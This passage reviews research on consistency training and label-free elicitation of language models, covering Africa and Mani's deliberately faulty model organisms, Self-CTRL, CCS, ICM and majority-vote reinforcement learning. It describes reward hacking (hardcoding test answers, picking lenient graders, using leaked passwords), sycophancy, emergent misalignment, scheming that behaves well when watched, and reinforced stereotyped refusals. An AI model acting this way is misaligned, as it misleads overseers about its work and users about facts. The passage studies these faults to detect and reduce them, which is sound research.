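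Pres and colleagues' framework applies a sycophancy penalty to prompts that mean the same but reveal different user preferences. "I like answer A" fits this description fairly well, but "I looked it up and it's A" doesn't because it adds information. A similar problem may cause the refusals of harmless requests, since the text around an alarming phrase can either disguise a harmful request or show that the request is innocent.

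Better targets didn't solve this in the experiments of Gupta and colleagues. One version of BCT drew its targets from the same Bayesian formula, with users right 80% of the time. Another used the known answers to train the model to accept right cues and resist wrong ones. Both versions reduced the harm to useful cues, but they also reduced the protection against bad ones, and neither was selective. Gupta and colleagues cite more promising evidence from Wang and colleagues, who rewarded models for correct answers when the cue was right half the time. Those models still benefited from right cues, but this method depends on labels, which consistency training was supposed to make unnecessary.

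### Agreement between words and actions

A model can also be inconsistent with its own description of itself. Asked how it handles requests that encourage discrimination, Llama 3.1 8B said it would not produce stereotypes. Asked to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers, it did so. Several of the researchers who called for self-consistency training built a method for such cases, which Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, describe. The model states a rule in one conversation and responds to a request in another, and a score φ is high if the rule predicts the response. Reinforcement learning then raises the score by minimising

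λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

λ sets how much the training changes the model's behaviour and how much it changes the model's description of that behaviour. At λ = 1, only the behaviour changes, so Llama would learn to refuse the request. At λ = 0, only the description changes, so Llama would learn to say that it writes such arguments. Both outcomes are equally consistent, but the first makes the model safer, while the second makes its description more accurate and leaves the unsafe behaviour in place.

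The researchers first trained only the model's description of its own behaviour, in a setting where they could check it exactly. They taught a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads. For half the coins, they also taught it to state that chance. For 40 of the others, they rewarded it for stating a number that fitted its own flips. If the model produced eight heads in ten flips of a coin, stating 0.8 would give a log-likelihood of −5.0, higher than the −6.9 for stating 0.5.

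They kept the last ten coins out of this training. For those coins, the fit between the model's stated chances and its own flips rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. A model that had learned the true chances for all 90 other coins reached 0.62. The stated chances also moved closer to the true ones, because the flips already reflected the true chances. If the model had learned to flip the coins wrongly, the same reward would have taught it to report the wrong chances.

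In the second setting, the model wrote short rules about how it handles sensitive requests, such as those that invite hate speech. Training the descriptions raised another model's success at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Training the behaviour instead reduced failures on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%, without a large increase in refusals of harmless requests.

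This kind of training has its own trivial solution, which is for the model to state a vague rule, such as "I respond when it is appropriate", that would fit almost any behaviour. Pres and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the model judge each response several times in different roles, such as a utilitarian or someone who believes in strict duties. A precise rule should lead all these judges to the same verdict. The judges check only whether the response follows the rule, so the gain in safety depended on the model already stating good rules.

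## Can consistency training strengthen bad behaviour?

Most methods in the last section spread a model's behaviour on clean prompts to other prompts, so they depend on that behaviour being good. In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute tested what happens when that behaviour is bad. They gave models known faults, trained the models to agree with themselves, and measured each fault before and after. They found that some faults usually became rarer, but sycophancy usually did not.

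### Models with deliberate faults

Africa and Mani fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to show one of four faults. They trained each of the five smaller models five times per fault and each of the two largest once per fault, which made 108 faulty models. Researchers call these "model organisms", after the animals biologists study in place of humans.

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. The training examples were low-stakes, such as code that passes a test because it contains the expected answers. The evaluation had 24 tasks, some of which let the model choose a lenient grader or use a leaked password.

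Emergent misalignment is broad misconduct that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad example. Here the examples were subtly risky financial advice. The test used open questions on other subjects, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that doesn't hold in general. The researchers selected restaurant reviews so that those mentioning "ambiance" were always positive, then tested the models on reviews that broke the pattern.

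To induce sycophancy, the experiment used about 20 examples in which a user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The test measured how often the model also confirmed wrong answers.

Each faulty model then went through seven kinds of consistency training. Two were BCT and ACT, which match a model's outputs or activations on paired prompts. In the other five, the model wrote its own training labels:

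- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one the model finds most probable per word.
- Diverse decoding generates three answers in different ways, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format.
- Self-refinement has the model write a draft and then improve it.
- Self-rewarding has the model score its answer from 0 to 5 and puts the score in front of the answer.

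### Which faults grew

The table shows average changes in percentage points for the models with up to 20 billion parameters. For the five label-writing methods, it gives the range of their averages. The last column covers all methods and model sizes.

| Fault | Rate before | Label-writing methods | BCT | ACT | Runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −27.7 to −1.5 | −48.5 | −55.2 | 63% |
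| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −5.3 to +0.2 | −17.5 | −17.2 | 72% |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | −3.9 to +2.5 | −13.2 | +9.5 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | −1.7 to +7.8 | +10.0 | +18.8 | 25% |

ACT cut reward hacking by 55.2 points and emergent misalignment by 17.2, but raised sycophancy by 18.8. Spurious correlations showed no overall trend. (The paper gives a total of 602 runs, which seems to count ACT and BCT together as 80. Its detailed results have 80 runs for each, or 682 in all.)

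Results varied so much between runs that Africa and Mani rely mainly on the share of runs that improved. A run counts as improved only if the fault became rarer, so the 75% of sycophancy runs that did not improve may include some that stayed the same. Six results were statistically significant after correcting for the 28 combinations of method and fault tested. ACT and BCT each reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, while ACT and self-confidence each increased sycophancy. These results are probably less certain than the tests suggest, because the tests treat every run as independent even though the same faulty models went through several methods.

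The large effects of ACT and BCT may also partly reflect damage to the models. After this training, the models scored 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Models trained with the label-writing methods scored about 52%. A model that can no longer follow a task may also be unable to hack it. In the sycophancy test, the judge had to classify every reply, even a confused one, as agreement or correction. The paper's tables of general ability conflict, so the extent of the damage is uncertain.

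### Picking the highest-scoring answer

One possible cause is that these methods choose faulty answers as labels. Africa and Mani prove a proposition about any method that samples k answers to a prompt, scores them and keeps the best. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is faulty. Then

P(chosen answer is faulty) = average of η(highest of the k scores)

Adding more answers never lowers the highest score. So if η never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be faulty as a single random answer, and the risk never falls as k grows. If η never rises with the score, selection never increases the risk.

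For example, suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half get a low one. If 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones are faulty, a random answer is faulty half the time. Now suppose the model samples three answers and the one with the highest score is chosen. At least one of the three has a high score with probability 7/8, so the chosen answer is faulty with probability 7/8 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.4, or 57.5%. Larger samples bring this closer to 60% but never above it.

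Africa and Mani found that η was mostly flat. In one typical case, the share of faulty answers ranged only from 47% to 56% between groups with different scores. Selection can't move the share of faulty labels outside that range, so it can't explain changes of 20 points or more. The curves are probably flat because the scores measure something other than good conduct. Self-confidence, for instance, favours predictable text, and for a model trained to hack, a hack can be as predictable as an honest solution.

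The clearest exception was reward hacking by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its highest-scoring answers were faulty somewhat less often than its lowest-scoring ones, so the proposition predicts a reduction, and hacking did fall. (One of the paper's captions reads this curve the other way round.)

Africa and Mani also varied the number of samples, k, from 1 to 16 for reward hacking on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. With k = 1 there are no alternative samples to choose from, yet hacking fell by 17.1% with self-confidence, 14.6% with diverse decoding and 22.0% with self-rewarding. Higher values of k beat these results only once, and diverse decoding with k = 2 or k = 4 increased hacking. These percentages appear to be relative to a starting rate of 22.78%, so the largest drop would be only about five percentage points.

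### Training on a single answer

If selection isn't the main cause, training a model on its own text might be enough. To test this, the researchers trained models on one greedy answer per prompt, produced by always taking the most probable next word. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and emergent misalignment by 0.8. Three of the five label-writing methods reduced reward hacking by less than 7.1 points, though diverse decoding reduced it by far more.

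Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average under greedy training but rose by 4.2 to 7.8 points under four of the label-writing methods. Africa and Mani conclude that scoring and selecting answers strengthens sycophancy, but the evidence is weak. Only multi-view consistency differed significantly from greedy training, and that difference would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Only 30% of the greedy runs improved, close to the 25% for consistency training. The largest increases also came from self-refinement and self-rewarding, which don't choose between answers.

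Better evidence comes from a version in which a separately trained reward model picked the answers. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although it rose by just 1.5 points on average.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

The effect on sycophancy depended heavily on the starting model. A base model is trained only to predict text, while its instruction-tuned version is trained further to follow requests and satisfy human raters. The label-writing methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but barely changed it in the tuned version (−0.2 points). Reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both.

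These methods raised sycophancy by an average of about 4 points across the five smaller models. The base Llama model accounts for nearly all of this increase, so the average change in the other four must be close to zero. Africa and Mani suggest that instruction tuning protects against the effect. This seems plausible for Llama, but comparing one pair of models can't show whether it holds generally.

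### Where the labels come from

In another control, the researchers replaced some of the labels in the reward-hacking experiment with another model's answers. When half came from an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters, the reduction in hacking grew from 19.5% to 39.0%. When half came from the more capable Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the reduction shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%. Africa and Mani infer that the source of the labels matters more than their quality. But the 19.5% and 24.9% both come from training with no labels replaced, so chance alone can produce a gap of about five percentage points. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the smaller model was a base model or an instruction-tuned one.

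They conclude from these controls that the main cause is a distributional shift, meaning that the labels as a whole differ from what the faulty model would normally write. They define the shift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the labels and the model's own answers to the same prompts. The argument is mostly by elimination, and it doesn't fully explain the result at k = 1. A single random sample comes from the model's own distribution, so the shift should be close to zero, yet hacking still fell. The sampling settings made common answers somewhat more common, which could explain part of the fall. The choice of training prompts may explain more, because extra practice on one kind of task can change behaviour on others.

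### Brittle and stable faults

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training suppresses brittle faults, which change form or disappear when the prompt or sampling changes, and reinforces stable ones. Reward hacking can be brittle because the model may try a different trick each time, whereas sycophancy can be stable because the model can always praise the user and agree.

Training a model on its most common answer could strengthen bad behaviour if the bad answers are all the same. Suppose a model behaves badly in 60% of its answers and gives the same honest answer in the other 40%. If the bad answers are six different tricks, each making up 10% of the total, the honest answer is the most common one, and training on it reduces the bad behaviour. If all the bad answers say "Yes, that's right", that becomes the most common answer, and training on it increases the bad behaviour.

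Training that does use votes gives some independent support. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for matching their own most common answer. This mostly reinforced whichever behaviour was already dominant, and it strengthened stereotyped refusals more than varied harmful answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes mathematics problems on which a model got worse during such training, and attributes this to repeated rewards for wrong majority answers.

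Africa and Mani tested the idea by comparing the labels that two instruction-tuned Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, gave to the same prompts. The labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. However, this measures disagreement between two models, while the explanation concerns how one model behaves when its prompt changes. The tasks also differ in how much responses vary, since even honest programs vary more than honest answers about a greatest common divisor.

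The other faults fit this explanation less well. The paper describes emergent misalignment as coherent misconduct that spreads across subjects, which sounds stable, but consistency training usually suppressed it. Rating a review by whether it mentions ambiance is also a simple, repeatable habit, but that fault showed no trend under consistency training.

The results differed again for the two 70-billion-parameter models. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23.0 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, which would make the fault stable. They proposed this after seeing the result, and the ten runs for each fault came from only two faulty models. A stronger test would reword the prompts, measure how often each fault persists, and use those figures to predict the effect of training beforehand.

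### Why earlier work found less sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues found that ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy, the opposite of Africa and Mani's result. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models whose answers to clean prompts were usually sound, so training spread good behaviour. Africa and Mani's model organisms were already sycophantic, often even when answering clean prompts.

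Irpan and colleagues warn that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe if bad responses to clean prompts aren't filtered out. Han and colleagues describe a similar limit on their on-policy method, which needs at least one version of the prompt to make the original model behave well.

An experiment by Gautam and colleagues also supports this account. They fine-tuned three models on harmful examples that came with a particular instruction, so that the models misbehaved mainly when the instruction was present. They then used BCT to train the models to respond to prompts with the instruction as they did to prompts without it. Misbehaviour fell almost to zero. These models also had a deliberately induced fault, but BCT could still train them on the good answers they gave without the instruction.

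The account fits Africa and Mani's published example of sycophancy training less well. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, so it contains no opinion for the model to agree with. The wrapped prompt gives a user's wrong answer and asks whether it is right. Copying the model's clean solution should encourage it to correct the user. This study's versions of ACT and BCT also compare the prompts over their overlapping endings, but these two prompts end in different words. The comparison may therefore have missed most of the relevant text, which could have contributed to both the rise in sycophancy and the low MMLU scores.

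### Limits and later studies

Africa and Mani acknowledge that the faults they induced may not behave like faults that arise in ordinary training. A habit learned from 20 arithmetic examples could be easier to strengthen or remove than one that developed over a model's whole training.

Language models also judged many of the answers. For emergent misalignment, the researchers varied the judge's cutoff, and at least 96% of runs improved at each one. But in the main results for the label-writing methods, only about 61% of the smaller models' runs improved at the usual cutoff, so the two analyses don't seem to cover the same runs.

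The study did not test scheming, in which a model hides its real aims and behaves well when it expects to be watched. Africa and Mani expect scheming to be a coherent fault, and their explanation implies that consistency training could reinforce it. The training might instead leave scheming unchanged, because the penalty has nothing to correct if the model behaves well on both versions of every training prompt.

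The closest follow-up came from Gupta and colleagues later in 2026. They trained ordinary instruction-tuned models, which then followed cues less, as Africa and Mani's account of the starting model would predict. A control trained the models on their own clean answers, without cues, and its effect depended on the model. It reduced how often Gemma 2 2B followed the trained cue by about two thirds as much as BCT did, but it made Llama 3.1 8B follow cues more.

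Consistency training can also strengthen a fault in an ordinary model. Imran and colleagues found that BCT made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to follow one type of cue that was not used in the training. Gautam and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B in conversations where the user keeps rejecting its answers. All three methods that match internal states made the model's replies more distressed, but BCT did not. Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, and testing again for harmful behaviour afterwards on a model of the size developers intend to release.

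## Can coherence replace labels when nobody knows the right answers?

Consistency training copies a model's behaviour from one prompt to another, so someone must first judge whether that behaviour is good. People may not be able to judge reliably for some tasks, such as checking a very long program. Their labels will then contain mistakes, and a model trained on those labels may learn to repeat the mistakes or to write whatever people find convincing.

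Several researchers have asked whether coherence could replace labels when nobody knows the right answers. They assume that a pretrained model has already learned a lot about what is true, even if its answers don't always show it, because knowing what is true helps to predict text. Training would then only need to draw this knowledge out.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues called their method contrast-consistent search (CCS). It starts by answering every yes/no question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model reads both texts, and the researchers record its activations at the end of each. The most obvious difference between the texts is the last word, so CCS removes its effect by subtracting the average activations of all "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and doing the same for the "No" texts. The remaining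 difference should mostly reflect which statement is true.

The probe turns a weighted sum of these activations into a number between 0 and 1. Training chooses the weights that minimise the average of the two penalties described earlier, one on incoherence and one on indecision:

(p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

To answer a new question, the probe averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no).

Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. This was somewhat better than asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards one of the answers, which gave 67.2%, but much worse than a probe trained on the right answers, which reached 83.7%.

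Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggests that the activations still contained the right answers. However, the models behaved similarly when the added questions had correct answers, so the unusual prompt may simply have confused UnifiedQA.

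Most of CCS's accuracy seems to come from comparing the two texts, and very little from the coherence penalty. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data varies most. They applied it to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations, with no coherence penalty, and it was right 70.1% of the time.

### Other features with the same loss

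Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't single out truth. A probe can instead track any feature that divides questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. If it outputs p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 for questions with an even number, and the reverse for the rest, the two outputs always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0. Both terms of the loss are then zero, which is the lowest loss that a probe tracking the truth could reach.

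Their second theorem covers probes whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No". Replacing each number with 1 minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer but leaves the total just as far from 1. Doing this for selected questions can produce any pattern of answers. The loss stays the same if its second term treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, as in a corrected version that Farquhar and colleagues used.

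The theorems show that such probes exist, but training might never find them. For example, a weighted sum of activations probably can't count letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice, mostly with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. The unsupervised methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly instead, and PCA mostly identified it too.

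In a more realistic test, the prompt described Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the one expressed in the review. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer at the end of the prompt. In another test, Alice classified texts by topic and always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Although her opinion of the final text did not appear in the prompt, almost half the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values. PCA was mostly accurate in this test.

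One response is to add more rules. Hess and Levine propose replacing the first term of the loss with the distance between the probe's credences and the nearest coherent ones, measured over many related claims that are each worded in several ways. This should exclude features like "Banana". If such words were assigned to claims at random, a probe that followed them would often accept P and Q separately but reject "P and Q".

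More coherence rules would help less in the Alice case. A language model has to predict text by people with many different views, so it probably represents what different political and religious groups believe. Farquhar and colleagues argue that these beliefs can satisfy the same rules as the model's own knowledge. If so, a stricter coherence penalty would still leave several sets of beliefs that satisfy it, and the probe would tend to pick whichever was most prominent in the activations.

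### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second source of information, which is the pretrained model's own sense of which labels belong together. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), labels a whole set of claims as true or false and then trains the model on those labels. It looks for the labels with the highest score:

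α × Σ ln P(label i | claim i and all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each claim, ICM shows the model all the other labelled claims and records the probability that the model gives to that claim's label. The number α sets the weight of the sum.

The logical checks are simple. For example, two different answers to a maths problem can't both be correct, and reply A can't be better than reply B if B is better than A.

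Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. One is that honesty is more harmless than lying, another is that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the other two are the reverse of these. Logic allows four ways to label them. The model predicts that the honesty and correct-code claims will get the same label, which leaves two ways, and it gives "true" a higher probability than "false" for both. Because the model has already learned what "harmless" means, mutual predictability can distinguish the right labels from the same labels with true and false swapped, which the CCS loss can't do.

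Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. It picks a claim, preferring those with a logical connection to claims it has already labelled, and gives it the label the model finds most probable.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it changes the labels involved to the consistent combination with the highest score.
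4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on.

The last rule helps the search escape a poor start. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has about a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and a 2% chance at the thousandth.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters after they learned from different labels. The last column is for a CCS probe.

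| Task | Labels from people or known answers | ICM labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% (known answers) | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% (known answers) | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% (one person's judgement) | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% (known answers) | 79.7% | – |

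The last task is the closest to the intended use, because human annotators were right only about 60% of the time and their labels would have been unreliable.

Wen and colleagues then used a faster version of ICM to train a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, a reward model learned from these labels, and the assistant trained on its rewards. On average, the assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. Another Anthropic reward model produced these scores, so the comparison depends on that model's accuracy. When Wen and colleagues tested the reward models, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was better on average. It reached 66% on two difficult test sets where most of the others were close to guessing.

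The ICM paper also includes a task on which the method should fail. ICM had to pick the better of two poems according to an imagined person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but it wasn't told about this preference. It did no better than guessing. Nothing in the pretrained model connects a good poem with the sun, so coherence can't reveal the preference. A label-free method can only find a concept that the model already associates with the description of the task, so a person with an unusual preference has to supply it.

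### How much of ICM is needed?

Wen and colleagues also tested ICM without its logical checks. Accuracy was only moderately lower on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search almost always ended in the trivial solution of giving every claim the same label, which is easy to predict. They conclude that mutual predictability is the main reason ICM works, and that the logical checks mostly prevent this kind of collapse.

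Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026) that much of the gain doesn't require either part. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Even with random labels, the examples show the model what kind of task it is and how to answer.

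They then used the model's answers from one round as the examples for the next, which is called bootstrapping, and corrected contradictions between rounds. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap. The method doesn't calculate mutual predictability, although using earlier answers as examples may increase it indirectly.

They also found a problem with the TruthfulQA result. Each question in this dataset has several possible answers, and the consistency check required two answers to share a label exactly when their true labels matched, so it relied on the known labels. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government. The suggested answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and the check requires them to be all true or all false. They can't all be the biggest, so the model can label them all false without having the right answer.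 The 90.9% in the table is therefore not good evidence that the method works without labels.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results on the other two tasks they tried. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own. The simpler methods support the broader claim that a pretrained model can learn these tasks with few or no labels, but it is less clear that ICM's search is a reliable way to do it.

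Even the simpler methods kept up with training on known answers only when the dataset was small. When training examples increased from about 2,000 to 30,000, accuracy with known answers rose by about ten percentage points, while accuracy with the model's own labels mostly stayed the same or collapsed. This makes sense if a small amount of training mainly draws out what a model already knows, while a large amount teaches it new information about the task, which its own labels can't supply.

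### Coherence as a short description

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a list of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole list:

log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2 | answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 3 | answers 1 and 2) + …

The negative of this is roughly the number of bits needed to write the list down in the best code based on the model's probabilities, so maximising coherence in this sense means choosing the answers with the shortest description.

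In one of the paper's examples, a model answers two questions about which sauce it uses, one for burgers and one for fries. It assigns a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both, and 0.175 to mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. The first pair of answers takes 1.74 bits to encode and the second takes 2.51, so the first is more coherent. But for burgers alone, mustard (0.35) is more likely than mayonnaise (0.3), and for fries alone, ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise. Answering the questions separately would therefore miss the most probable combination.

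ICM's score is similar, but it predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. This makes it easier to get a high score from labels that support only each other. Suppose two claims are always both true or both false, and the model assigns a 99% probability to both being false. If ICM labels both true, each label predicts the other perfectly, so mutual predictability is at its maximum. The description-length score is −6.6 bits for labelling both true and almost zero for labelling both false.

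The theory then treats description length as a regulariser. Someone has N questions with known answers, drawn at random from a larger set, and chooses the full list of answers that does best on

accuracy on the N known answers − a penalty that grows with description length

Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen list's accuracy on all the questions is at least

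1 − √( (4L + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N )

where L is the number of bits the pretrained model needs to describe the true answers. For example, suppose there are 10,000 known answers and δ is 0.05. If the true answers take 100 bits, accuracy is at least 80%. If they take 1,000 bits, the guarantee falls to 37%.

The guarantee depends on the pretrained model, because L is small only if that model already assigns fairly high probability to the complete list of true answers. Where a popular misconception is more predictable than the truth, the penalty favours the misconception. Qiu and colleagues prove that the best model to use is the one closest to the distribution that generates the true answers, and they argue that a pretrained language model is the best approximation available. But a language model learns to approximate the text that people write, including their mistakes.

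Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that coherence might lead a model to a conspiracy theory. They answer that a pretrained model has learned so many facts that most false systems would conflict with some of them. This seems right for a conspiracy theory that contradicts most of what people write, but less so for a mistake most writers share. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether what the model has learned is always enough to identify the best set of beliefs.

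The formula also needs labels, and it guarantees nothing when N is zero. To explain methods that use no labels, Qiu and colleagues conjecture that pretraining has already taken the place of the known answers, so that maximising coherence alone is equivalent to the full method under certain conditions. They also warn that accuracy can suffer greatly when the questions have little to do with the labelled data. Questions that nobody can answer are likely to be of this kind, so the theory offers the least assurance for the questions people would most want to use it on.

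One experiment suggests that comparing answers can reveal errors that a weak judge would otherwise miss. GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately misleading solutions to hard maths problems, and a model with only 0.6 billion parameters judged them. The small model gave the misleading solutions higher probabilities when it saw them one at a time. But honest solutions to related problems made one another more predictable than misleading ones did. GPT-5 wrote the misleading solutions on request, so they may be easier to detect than errors that arise naturally or errors by a model that has learned to avoid detection.

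### Harder datasets

Most tests of label-free methods use convenient data, in which truth is the most prominent feature, about half the claims are true and every claim has a definite answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets that lack each of these properties. They tested CCS, PCA and bootstrapped prompts, which take less compute than ICM and stood in for it. They also trained a probe with labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, and tested whether it worked on harder ones.

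To make another feature prominent, Canavan and colleagues added a remark to maths problems saying that a professor had given a certain answer, which was chosen at random from a right one and a wrong one. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation of one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense lowered it by less than two. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed dealing with distracting features by grouping similar pairs of activations and subtracting each group's average. This made little difference to CCS or PCA when Canavan and colleagues tried it on the professor's remarks.

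The methods' answers also tracked the wrong feature of the text when it stood out more than the one the question was about. When the question was whether politicians' statements were factually correct, almost all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the question was whether online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompts gave answers that matched the comments' toxicity about as closely as their explicitness, or more closely.

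The second group of tests used unbalanced training data. One task was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. In real use, nearly all sequences would be safe. Canavan and colleagues measured the chance that a method gives a safe sequence a better score than a malicious one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no label-free method scored above 0.75. The best score, 0.87, came from the probe trained on labelled number comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this probe scored only 0.67.

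Imbalance didn't always hurt performance. On maths problems, CCS and PCA worked about as well as usual when every training solution was wrong, but significantly worse when every solution was right. Canavan and colleagues found the first result surprising. If all the solutions are wrong, every text ending in "true" is false, so subtracting the average "true" activations should also remove the information about truth.

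To test the methods on questions with no right answer, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as views on gun rights. A good method would give the opinions scores near the middle. The researchers measured how much of the spread in scores came from the maths problems. This share would be close to 100% for an ideal method and 50% for one that scored both kinds of claim the same way. It was below 60% for every method, including some that were good at the maths. The researchers' summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that bootstrapped prompts marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. For CCS, part of the problem may be the second term in its loss, which penalises indecision even when a claim has no right answer.

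Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combined the CCS loss with the labelled loss from the easy task, so that the labels could exclude irrelevant features. The other, called ensembling, combined the scores of 128 or 256 different probes, in case some of them tracked the truth. Each probe was weighted either by its agreement with the others or by its performance on the easy task. Both remedies helped in some tests, but neither worked reliably across the three challenges. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods whose scores for the politicians' statements depended more on accuracy than on political leaning, but they failed on the online comments.

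### Majority votes as rewards

Reinforcement learning can also train a model without labels. The model answers each question many times, and each answer earns a reward if it matches the most common one. Test-time reinforcement learning applies this to the test questions, which is possible because the reward doesn't use the correct answers. The most common answer is a pseudo-label, so the method risks the confirmation bias described earlier.

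If training continues until the model always gives its most common answer to each question, its final accuracy is the share of questions on which that answer was right. Suppose there are 100 questions. On 60 of them, the model is right 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 20% of the time. On the other 40, it is right 20% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy starts at 32% and rises to 60%, but its accuracy on the second group falls from 20% to zero. If only 20 questions belonged to the first group and 80 to the second, overall accuracy would fall from 24% to 20%. The reward would rise to its maximum in both cases, so it can't show whether accuracy is rising or falling.

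This fits the results of Khattar and colleagues, who found that voting mostly reinforced the dominant behaviour. Elhady and colleagues took votes across languages, which probably avoided many wrong majorities because an error caused by the wording in one language is less likely to appear in the others.

Some gains from label-free rewards may be due to leaked benchmark questions. Wen and colleagues note that several studies which rewarded confident answers used Qwen models on maths or coding problems. They cite evidence that some benchmark questions had leaked into these models' training data, and that the models improve on those benchmarks even with random rewards. Elhady and colleagues also used a Qwen model in their experiment, though this doesn't show that leaked questions caused its improvement.

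Without an anchor, longer training can also make the network collapse completely into a trivial solution, such as answering "1" to every question, which earns the full reward.

Two experiments without voting show how such a collapse can develop. Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned models on labels that the models regenerated throughout training. On the larger datasets, accuracy sometimes fell to 50–55% within two passes through the data. Generating the labels once and keeping them fixed prevented the collapse, probably because the model's new mistakes could no longer affect its targets. But fixed labels gave no improvement over training on the smaller datasets.

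Qiu and colleagues had a small Llama model repeatedly revise its answers to 100 maths problems, using its other answers as examples in the prompt. In early attempts, the model sometimes settled on a narrow set of coherent but poor answers. They reduced this by generating half of the new answers with the model's original prompt. Average accuracy then rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, and accuracy also improved on problems outside the set.

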